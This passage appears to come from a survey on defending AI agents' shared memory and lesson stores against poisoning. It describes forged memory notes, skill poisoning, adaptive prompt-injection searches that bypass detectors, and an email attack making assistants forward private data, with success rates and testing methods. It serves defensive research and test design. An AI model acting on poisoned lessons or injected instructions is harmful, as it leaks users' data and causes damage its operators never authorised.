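Signatures failed because the attacker was an authorized writer, such as a hijacked plugin. The anomaly detector failed because forged and genuine notes looked alike, with genuine notes scoring between 0.111 and 0.286 on its familiarity scale and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294. In federated learning, a poisoned update hides in the same way within the normal variation among honest updates. But the detector was a stand-in that compared words, so its results don't directly measure how well A-MemGuard works, because A-MemGuard compares lines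 of reasoning.

SENTINEL lost a third of legitimate skips, despite its clean result on 326 records, because the test material was different. Rahman and Kim wrote the genuine notes in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected the style that read like an audit log. An operator whose agents write mostly in that style would lose far more than a third.

GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results as GPT-4o, but the reworded forgeries fooled the smaller Llama-3.1-8B only 44% of the time. Rahman and Kim conclude that the threat grows as models become more capable, because more capable models are better at picking up the implied message. Three models, two from the same family, are weak evidence for such a trend.

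The cycle of defense and attack was faster than in federated learning, where two years passed between Krum and the z-based attack. It also took the attacker less effort. Adaptive attacks on aggregation rules required estimates of honest updates or a search for the best scaling factor, whereas a language model can reword a paragraph on request. In both fields, the first tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defense. SENTINEL's designers did at least try an adaptive attack, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did with DnC.

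### Checking that an action took place

Proof-of-Execution Memory, or *PoEM*, ignores what the memory says. The code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate ledger of the safety checks it has run. For each check it stores the action, its subject (such as a particular data source), a step number, and a code

mᵢ = HMACₖ(action, subject, step, mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key k. Because each code depends on the previous one, nobody without the key can insert or alter an event unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a check, PoEM verifies the chain and looks for an event with the same check and subject. If it finds none, it runs the check. With 1,000 events in the ledger, this takes about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for one call to the language model.

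Rewording a forged note doesn't help an attacker, because PoEM never reads the note. Rahman and Kim also attacked the ledger directly with a forged event, a real event for a different subject, and a note stating that the source was exempt from checking. PoEM blocked all three. However, the designers chose these attacks themselves, and the history of DnC shows that a later attack can reveal much that the designers' own tests missed.

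Rahman and Kim acknowledge that PoEM protects only the decisions an operator has connected to it, so a forged note can still cause harm through some other action. They also acknowledge that an old check permits skips indefinitely, even if the data have changed since, and that the protection fails if an attacker obtains the key. In addition, the ledger's format has no field for a check's result, so as described, a check that ran and failed would also justify a later skip.

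PoEM suits an agent's memory of its own work better than a store of other agents' lessons. Its ledger is trustworthy because the attacker cannot change the code that writes it. A contributor to a shared store, however, runs its own code and could log events that never happened. Many lessons also contain a recommended procedure rather than a report of a past check, so there is no event to look up in the ledger. PoEM could still protect the agent that reads a lesson by making it run its own safety checks, regardless of the claims in the lesson.

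### When the recorded success is real

A lesson can be bad even when the records supporting it are accurate. Suppose an agent fixes a fault by clearing a cache, which works on every server where the cache holds only temporary files. A ledger would confirm that each of those sessions succeeded. But if the lesson leaves out the condition about temporary files, another agent may clear a cache that holds the only copy of someone's work.

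Zhang, He and colleagues built an attack based on this principle in *SkillPoison* (October 2026). The attacker cannot alter what agents did or whether they succeeded, but it chooses which verified successes the system learns from and attaches notes that credit one particular behavior. The behavior was right in all the chosen sessions, but the resulting skill applies it where it is wrong.

The table shows results for two systems that build skills. The attack success rate is the fraction of tasks that the agent solved without the attack but got wrong with it, in a way that showed the targeted behavior.

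| Task | AutoSkill: accuracy before and after | AutoSkill: attack success | Trace2Skill: accuracy before and after | Trace2Skill: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94%, 24% | 73.7% | 92%, 13% | 71.1% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80%, 58% | 17.9% | 79%, 4% | 95.7% |
| Writing data analysis code | 54%, 44% | 30.6% | 54%, 36% | 36.6% |

An accuracy of 4% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the skill must have reversed most of the agent's answers. But the attacker in these tests was unusually powerful, and appears to have chosen all 15 sessions that the systems used to build each skill. In the PoisonedEvolution tests, the attacker contributed only three of the 30 records.

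Zhang and colleagues also tested PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack, whose records contain openly harmful actions. In a preliminary study of 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24, kept only part of the harmful behavior in nine, and learned all of it in three. PoisonedEvolution fully succeeded in none of its 18 attempts, although its designers had reported a 61.5% success rate on Trace2Skill. In the main experiment, which used different tasks, its success rate reached 93.6% on one of them. How well a filter performs against such attacks therefore depends heavily on the tasks used in the test.

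The attacker's notes were essential in some cases. Removing them raised accuracy with AutoSkill from 24% to 96% on the first task and from 58% to 90% on the second. A store could weaken the attack by accepting session records but ignoring contributors' explanations of why a session succeeded. That would not be enough for the coding task, where removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44% to 45%. A filter for that task would also have to detect where the recommended behavior stops working, and a set of successful sessions doesn't contain that information.

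## How to test a filter against an attacker who adapts to it

Most published results on lesson filters come from static tests. A more informative test, like Rahman and Kim's test of SENTINEL, needs an attacker who adapts to the filter. The tester therefore has to decide how much the attacker knows and how many attempts and resources to allow.

Cryptographers have a long-standing answer to the first of these questions. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. An army can replace a leaked key much more easily than it can replace the whole system. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design.

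Most lesson filters have nothing that works like a key, though PoEM's ledger uses a secret key that an operator can change. A perplexity limit or a list of suspicious phrases is part of a filter's design, and a patient contributor may be able to work it out by watching which lessons get in.

### Adaptive tests of image classifiers and data filters

Machine learning researchers learned to test defenses this way on *adversarial examples*, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attempts to classify such images correctly kept failing, so some researchers tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker:

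- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. It can train a substitute and practice on that.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, with all its parameters.

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered digits from a zero-knowledge attacker, but a perfect-knowledge attacker beat it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than it needed without a detector. They also found that the most obvious way to set up an adaptive attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the tester built the attack badly.

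Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified a common reason for such failures. Standard attacks use gradients to find which changes to an image bring them closer to success. Some defenses made these gradients useless, so the attacks failed even though images that could fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined from a single conference by using attacks that worked around this problem. A lesson filter that gives no feedback could mislead testers in a similar way, by stopping an automated search even if the filter is easy to get past.

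Designers of defenses increasingly tested them with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defense.

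Filters for training data are a closer parallel to lesson filters, since they also screen contributions from outsiders. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five filters that remove unusual examples before training. The older attacks tested all failed against these filters. The paper's new attacks got past them with poisoned data equal to only 3% of the clean data, raising the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a movie review classifier from 12% to 29%.

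One of Koh and colleagues' methods places poisoned examples close together. A filter that removes examples far from their nearest neighbors will keep such a group, however far it is from everything else. Other filters depend on averages, which a few examples hardly move. Against those, Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful examples within the filter's limit, much as attackers of federated learning search for the largest update that a rule will accept.

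### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 defenses against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The defenses used carefully worded prompts, trained the model on known attacks, screened text with a detector or relied on a secret.

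Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

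The table shows part of the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. It compares a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark to the evolutionary search, which had up to 800 attempts. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries the same actions.

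| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so someone who used it to test Spotlighting on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited Spotlighting. PIGuard did stop the fixed attack on Gemini, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard was the most resistant of these defenses on Gemini, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

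MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how the second run works. On a third model, Llama-3.3 70B, this secrecy lowered the attacker's success rate, but not enough to make the defense safe. A search with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time, and a search with no knowledge of it succeeded 76% of the time.

People were the most effective attackers. The competitors and the search both attempted 29 combinations of defense, model and task. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because many of them worked independently on each combination and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

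Most submissions in the competition failed, however. For example, one defense repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. With one setting of GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions against this defense succeeded. If every submission had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 500 submissions would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) also bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

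### Why lesson filters may differ

This doesn't prove that every lesson filter will fail, because the 12 defenses protect a model that reads untrusted text and acts on it in the same session. A malicious lesson has to get through more stages. It must pass the filter, survive any rewriting, be retrieved for the right task and then change what the agent does.

Nasr and colleagues also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen tasks, because nothing in the text could change the plan. PoEM and MemLineage are more like these defenses than like a detector, because they limit what a stored record can cause, whatever its wording.

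In other ways, filtering lessons is harder than detecting prompt injection. A prompt injection detector can look for instructions where there should be none, such as in a calendar entry. But lessons are supposed to contain instructions, and a harmful one may be just a plausible false statement.

Nasr and colleagues point out that even a good adaptive test cannot prove a defense robust. At best, it shows that the testers tried as hard as they could to break the defense and failed.

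### Three memory studies with different attackers

Studies of agent memory published in 2026 vary widely in how far the attacker adapts. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PipePoison, an attack in which the attacker knows nothing about the defense and gets no feedback from the real target. The attacker first improves a text over at most 50 rounds on its own copies of common agent systems, none of which has a defense. It then publishes the text where agents may read it and remember the contents.

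PipePoison succeeded 67% to 73% of the time without a defense and 41% to 66% of the time across eight defenses. A perplexity filter had little effect, and A-MemGuard lowered the rate to between 51% and 57%. A routine that finds and merges contradictory memories worked best, lowering the rate to between 41% and 48%. In a control without poisoned text, agents did what the attacker wanted only 0.35% of the time, so the attack caused nearly all of the successes.

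These rates are minimum losses, because the attacker did not try to get past the defenses. The rates without defenses could also go higher. When Zang and colleagues kept improving the text until it met a stricter standard, success rose from 73% to 91% on a target that matched the attacker's copy. On targets that didn't match, it fell to between 46% and 58%, because the text had become too specialized. Knowing the target's configuration therefore helps an attacker who has time to practice.

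*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used to test A-MemGuard, has an attacker who adapts to each defense. The attacker can send one email to an email assistant with long-term memory. The attack succeeds if the assistant later forwards private information to the attacker when its user brings up a sensitive subject, such as taxes or health. The attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory. Piet and colleagues used an evolutionary search to develop a separate attack for each combination of subject, memory type and defense, then measured success on cases not used in the search.

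The table shows attack success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. A dash means the defense doesn't apply to that type of memory.

| Defense | List of notes | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Searchable past conversations | Full recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only the user's own messages | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
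| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted material | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four defenses held up well against an attacker who adapted to them. They don't judge what a text says, so better wording gives the attacker little advantage. The fourth, a length limit, depends on the text and gave no protection with a list of notes. The design had 20 test cases for each type of memory, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The last defense has stronger support because Piet and colleagues also proved that it blocks this kind of theft.

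These defenses would be hard to use in a shared lesson store. The two rules about what to store work by keeping outside material out of memory, but a shared store exists to collect lessons from outside. Blocking actions after contact with untrusted material is possible, but then the email assistant could not read a message and reply to it without help from its user.

ShadowMem faced an attacker who knew even more. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, designed it to stop attacks that spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking steps. A small model keeps notes on anything relevant to security, and a judge reads the notes before each action and approves or blocks it. ShadowMem is not a lesson filter, and Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from its scope, but they tested it against several levels of knowledge:

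| What the attacker knew and could use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about ShadowMem | 8.3% |
| Its structure, prompts and criteria | 12.5% |
| The same, plus the judge's reasons and the notes | 12.5% |
| The same, with a stronger model writing the attacks | 25.0% |

Without ShadowMem, the original attack succeeded every time. The attacker gained nothing from the internal messages until it also had a stronger model. A test that gave the attacker full information but a weaker model would have missed half of the successes. The rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 test attacks, so the rise from 8.3% to 25.0% would be from two successes to six.

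The successful attacks by the stronger model show where ShadowMem is weak. In the case Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker supplied innocent explanations that ShadowMem could not check. A lesson filter often can't check such explanations either, because most lessons report events on somebody else's computer.

Wang and colleagues also tested ShadowMem without its special training. It stopped every original attack, but only by blocking legitimate tasks as well, none of which it completed. When the attacker targeted both the notes and the judge, 37.5% of attacks got through. Even a defense that rejects nearly everything in a static test can therefore fail against an adaptive attack.

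### Specifying the attacker

Results like these are hard to compare because each study gives its attacker different powers. A test of a lesson filter should state eight things about the attacker before it begins:

| Property | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Goal | A particular harmful action by an agent that uses the store, observed in an isolated test environment. A second goal is to get correct lessons rejected. |
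| Write access | Whether the attacker submits lessons, contributes session records, or can only publish material that other contributors' agents may read. |
| Attacker's share | The number of accounts and malicious lessons, as well as their share of the store, increased until the filter fails. |
| Knowledge of the filter | At least three levels: nothing, the general design, and everything except secret keys. |
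| Feedback | Whether the attacker learns nothing, learns which lessons got in, or also sees scores and reasons. |
| Attempts | The number of practice attempts on a copy and, separately, the number of submissions to the store under test. |
| Computing budget | The models that write the attacks and the amount of computation they may use. |
| Human effort | The number of people, their experience, their hours and what they gain by succeeding. |

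The attacker's goal in the test has to cover the whole path from submitting a lesson to changing what an agent does. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rate at which a stored entry takes effect from the success rate of the whole attack. If a filter admits 40% of malicious lessons and half of those change an agent's behavior, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Attackers may also want to keep good lessons out, for instance by making an honest record look like the outlier.

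Lin and colleagues group attackers by whether they can write to a memory directly, can only talk to the agent, or can only influence material the agent reads. A filter may do well against one group and badly against another, as signature checks do.

The test needs to specify the number of malicious lessons as well as the attacker's share, because the number mattered more in the PoisonedEvolution trials. Estimates of the share of phones an attacker could realistically control don't apply to accounts, which can be much cheaper.

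Testers should run attacks at every level of knowledge, even if the fully informed attacker fails. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that if a perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will fail too. That holds for the best possible attacks, but testers may not find them, as Min-Sum's success against Bulyan showed. For each level, testers should report the highest success rate found at that level or any lower one, since a better-informed attacker could use the same attack.

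Knowledge of the filter can also make up for missing feedback. If the filter is a public model with a leaked prompt, an attacker can build a copy and practice on it without limit, so limiting submissions to the real store does little. In Trojan Hippo, the attacker gets no feedback from the real assistant until private data arrives, but has already used a search to refine the attack on a test version that gave detailed feedback.

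Whether a filter passes a test can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could read the earlier responses. Testers should report the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, and continue well past the point where it seems to level off. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, but people broke defenses that the search had failed to break.

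Using several attacking models also helps. By combining three models, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as with the best single model. The models under attack also had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4, even though attacks on Claude succeeded slightly less often overall. A filter that uses a language model as its judge needs retesting whenever the operator changes that model or much stronger attacking models appear.

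A test should give the attacker a generous computing budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure if an attacker can overcome it with ordinary hardware, such as a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours. They recommend giving human testers full details of the defense and an easy way to try attacks. A filter's own designers can start by attacking it for a few hours, since they often know best where it is weak.

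### Controls and independent testers

Each test needs a control in which the same agents use the same store without the filter, and the attacker has the same budget. If the attack fails even without the filter, as the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini did, the test can't show whether the filter works. A second control should contain no malicious lessons, because agents sometimes take the harmful action without them.

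Testers should repeat both controls and the main test with the store's contents in different orders, because the same defense could look excellent in one order and useless in another. When Piet and colleagues put the 100 harmless sessions of Trojan Hippo in 20 random orders, success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 43 percentage points for the two types of memory they examined.

The results of an automated search need checking by hand, because the search optimizes a score that may not match real success. One of the searches by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which did not test the defense's robustness. They therefore checked all their successful attacks manually.

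People who did not design the filter should run the decisive test. Designers have an incentive to stop looking for weaknesses once their filter has survived a few attacks, and the designers of all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already run adaptive tests on them. DnC and SENTINEL have similar histories. The independent testers should choose their own attacks and be rewarded for breaking the filter, for example with prizes like those in the 2025 competition.

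The filter must also stay unchanged during the test. If its designers repair a weakness afterward, rerunning the old attacks only shows whether the repair works against those attacks. The testers have to search for new attacks, knowing how the filter was repaired.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

An operator might object that no real attacker would know a filter's prompts, thresholds and internal messages. Koh and colleagues concede that real attackers may lack some of the information they gave the attackers in their tests. Secrecy can also reduce the damage an attack does, as it did for MELON and for some federated learning rules.

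There are still good reasons to include such an attacker. Prompts leak, employees leave, and many operators will use filters whose code is public. Even without a leak, attackers have an advantage because they choose the goal. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker who tampers with training data to make particular predictions wrong knows which ones they are, while the defender does not. Someone who plants a lesson likewise knows which task it should affect and can practice on that task alone.

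As in federated learning, a test can still limit the attacker's accounts, submissions and access to other contributors' records. Assuming that an attacker will never learn how the filter works is riskier, because the operator may not notice when one does.

Testing several levels of attacker knowledge also shows how much an operator relies on secrecy. If a filter fails only when the attacker can read its internal messages, it may be acceptable for a store that keeps those messages private and can replace the filter quickly after a leak. If it fails when the attacker learns only which lessons the filter accepted, secrecy will not help much, because in most shared stores any contributor can find that out by searching for its own lesson.

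## What to measure before trusting a filter

A filter that rejects every lesson stops every attack but makes the store useless. A test that counts only blocked attacks would still rank it first. An operator therefore needs to measure how many useful lessons a filter rejects as well as how many attacks it stops, and to track how the lessons it admits affect an agent's behavior.

### Filters that reject everything

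*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a sanitizer that gives each candidate memory entry of a health records agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only high-scoring entries. In one run, GPT-4o-mini powered both the agent and the guard that helps set the scores. The sanitizer rejected all 23 candidate entries, including the benign ones. This kept malicious entries out but left the memory empty.

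With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the same sanitizer accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a stricter threshold would not have removed any of them. The clean result with GPT-4o-mini therefore came from low scores for every entry and did not show that the sanitizer could tell good entries from bad ones.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a reject-all filter as a control. Their 1,227-case benchmark, *MemPoison*, shares its name with the unrelated attack by Wang and colleagues. To measure how much rejecting everything hurts performance, they removed a necessary fact from the agent's initial memory and supplied it later as a legitimate update. With the reject-all filter, agents correctly completed only 2.2% of the tasks that needed the update. They also gave the attacker's answer 3.7% of the time with no malicious entry in memory,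 so a rate of about 4% on such a test may not reflect poisoning at all.

The benchmark's main comparison lacks this check on updates. The best defense there combined three methods and cut the rate of the attacker's answers from 62.6% to 10.7%. Its accuracy without an attack was 93.8%, compared with 94.4% for no defense. But the runs without an attack contained no later updates, and two of the three methods let the initial records in unchecked. A filter that let in all the initial records and then refused every update would also have scored about 94%, so the 93.8% is weak evidence that the combination accepts legitimate updates.

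A filter can also hurt normal performance without being effective against attacks. A plain perplexity filter lowered accuracy to 61.3% when there was no attack, and the attacks still succeeded 58.6% of the time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that one Llama-based policy for saving memories tended to block both malicious and legitimate entries.

### The cost when nobody attacks

False rejections matter because honest lessons usually far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a store receives 1,000 honest lessons and ten malicious ones, and its filter rejects 50 of the honest lessons (5%) and eight of the malicious ones (80%). About 86% of the rejected lessons are then honest.

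Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the downsides of four memory defenses with no attacker present. An agent answered 255 questions about long personal conversations. Bhowmik ran each setup three times, using the same model throughout.

| Defense | Legitimate items blocked | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Check of each turn's origin | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
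| Language model that screens new turns | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Language model that screens retrieved memories | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% |

No defense caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Accuracy also doesn't show how often a filter withholds useful memories. The screen for retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified suspicion. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. An agent is more likely to fail without a lesson when that lesson is the only one about an obscure error.

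The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. The origin check could not have blocked anything, because the dataset doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. Personal conversations contain few of the commands, file paths and error codes that can cause a filter to reject useful lessons as unusual. An operator has to measure false rejections on the kind of lessons its own agents write.

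An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the screen for retrieved memories reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. However, that condition used a different model from the baseline, and a new control showed that the model change accounted for 2.9 of those points. Losses can still be large elsewhere. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a prompt injection detector cut the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

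### Five measures to report together

A test report needs at least five measures, because a filter can do well on any one of them and still be useless or dangerous.

| Measure | Definition | What a test can miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned lessons admitted | Fraction of malicious lessons that enter the store | Attacks that failed only because the agent happened to ignore them |
| Legitimate lessons refused | The false rejection rate, including updates to older lessons | A filter that rejects nearly everything |
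| Harm in later tasks | Fraction of later tasks in which an agent does what the attacker wanted, compared with a control | Lessons that pass every check and then cause damage |
| Agents reached | Number of different agents that retrieve at least one malicious lesson | The difference between one misled agent and a whole fleet |
| Lasting effect | Harm by number of sessions since the lesson arrived, and after an attempt to remove it | Delayed attacks and incomplete repairs |

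The count of agents follows the definition of reach that Li and colleagues used in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. If F is the set of false lessons in the store and R(b) is the set of agents that retrieved lesson b, then

reach = |⋃ R(b)|, taken over all b in F

Reach counts each agent once, even if it retrieves several false lessons. If one false lesson reaches agents 1, 2 and 3 and another reaches agents 3 and 4, the reach is four.

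The malicious lessons a filter misses may be more harmful than the ones it catches, so multiplying the number it admits by the average harm of a stored malicious lesson can understate the risk. Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of poisoning. The table shows how often agents gave the attacker's answer with no defense, with a filter that checks for conflicts with existing memories, and with the best combination.

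| Kind of poisoning | No defense | Conflict filter | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several plausible records that mislead together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| A record that does harm only in a certain later situation | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

The conflict filter did best against the kind of attack that was least effective without a filter. The other two kinds are hard to catch at admission, because a filter checks records one at a time, with no information about which tasks will come later.

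### Storage, retrieval and action

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed malicious content through each stage. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, none with a separate filter. In one example, a document describes a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. Checking the original document would not reveal the problem, because it arises when the agent shortens the document.

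Averaged over the combinations, malicious content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases. Agents later recalled it in 76.1% and let it influence their decisions in 53.7%. The whole attack, including an effect outside the agent, succeeded in 50.3%. Most failures came after storage, mainly because the agent recalled the content without acting on it. A defender who measured only storage would therefore overestimate the harm in this test. Measuring only the final harm would not show how much of the protection came from the model, which the operator might replace.

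In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues also measured repair by asking the agent to clean up its memory after a successful poisoning. It removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but that figure fell to 56.1% when counting only cases where it also kept all the legitimate memories the test required. Resistance to attack and ease of repair were largely independent. In one combination, switching to the A-MEM memory system lowered attack success only from 59.0% to 56.5% but raised successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%.

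*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines later sessions more closely. The attacker adds text to one tool result in the first session and then does nothing more. The table shows results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, after a language model optimized the malicious text for each one.

| Memory system | Malicious content stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
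|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |

Ranking the tested memory systems only by how often they stored malicious content would be badly misleading. Graphiti stored it every time but had the fewest affected tasks. It keeps whole episodes but returns short facts about relations, which often leave out the malicious part. Mem0 stored the content least often, yet a larger share of its later tasks were affected.

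An attack's success in the session where it arrives is also a poor predictor of its later effect. On A-MEM, optimizing the attack text lowered immediate success from 25% to 19% but raised the share of runs affected later from 46% to 71%. Testing only the first session would have made the optimized text look less dangerous than the original.

Malicious content also spread to new entries as agents wrote down what they had done. In 63% of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved malicious content, at least some of it came from entries written or changed after the attack. Deleting the original entry would leave those later entries in place.

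The existing contents of the memory also affect whether an attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues repeated the test, with tasks from several domains, after loading about 50 harmless conversations. Letta still stored the malicious content 96% of the time, but none of its later tasks were affected. In 45% of Memora runs, the attack still affected at least one task. Sunil and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale. Their attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and about 7% of the time with six legitimate records in it. Testing on an empty store may therefore make a filter look less effective than it is, while testing on a full store may make it look more effective, because the other records also provide protection. Running the same test without the filter separates the filter's effect from that of the other records.

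MemSecBench and MemoryDojo each follow a single agent's memory, so neither measures how many agents a lesson reaches. In a shared store, one lesson could go through these stages separately in every agent that retrieves it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a filter makes no errors in n independent trials. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

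(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a filter makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n for large n. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 legitimate records, so the upper bound on its false rejection rate is about 0.9%. This result puts no bound on its rate of missed attacks, because the 326 records included no attacks.

The 0.9% figure applies only to records like those in the sample, so it doesn't contradict the much higher losses Rahman and Kim found with other notes.

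Small error rates also add up for an attacker who can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A filter that stops 326 out of 326 test attacks could still have a true failure rate of 0.9%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%, and showing this would take about 5,800 test attacks in a row without a success. If the operator could limit an attacker to ten attempts, about 580 test attacks would be enough.

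These calculations assume that real attempts resemble random draws from the attacks in the test, but an attacker has no reason to choose at random. A filter might stop 99.9% of the malicious lessons that testers generate and always admit the other 0.1%. An attacker who finds one of those lessons can reuse it and succeed every time. Because the bound applies only to the testers' collection of attacks, an adaptive attacker has to search for lessons that get through before testers count how often the filter fails.

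Many trials are also less independent than they look. The 1,227 MemPoison cases come from 373 families of related cases. With no errors in 1,227 independent trials, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%. If all the cases in a family have the same outcome, there are only 373 independent trials and the bound is 0.8%. Gao and colleagues addressed this in a second analysis that gave each family equal weight and resampled whole families to estimate the uncertainty. Repeated runs raise the same problem. Bhowmik's screen blocked nine turns, but these were the same three turns in each of three runs.

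### A model of reporting

Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, shows how to report such a test. Leong compared six defenses and a no-defense control on nine open models, with 40 attack runs and 40 attack-free runs for each combination, or 5,040 in total. Leong fixed the list of comparisons before collecting any data, and 108 of them were usable. Leong recorded separately whether the agent stored the malicious rule and whether it later sent out data. No agent sent out data in the 2,520 attack-free runs.

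For most results, Leong calculated 95% confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the observed results, allowing repeats, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their averages. The bootstrap fails when all the results are the same, because every new sample is identical. Leong used *Wilson intervals* in those cases. For no successes in 40 runs, the Wilson interval extends from 0% to about 9%, so the result does not show that the risk is zero.

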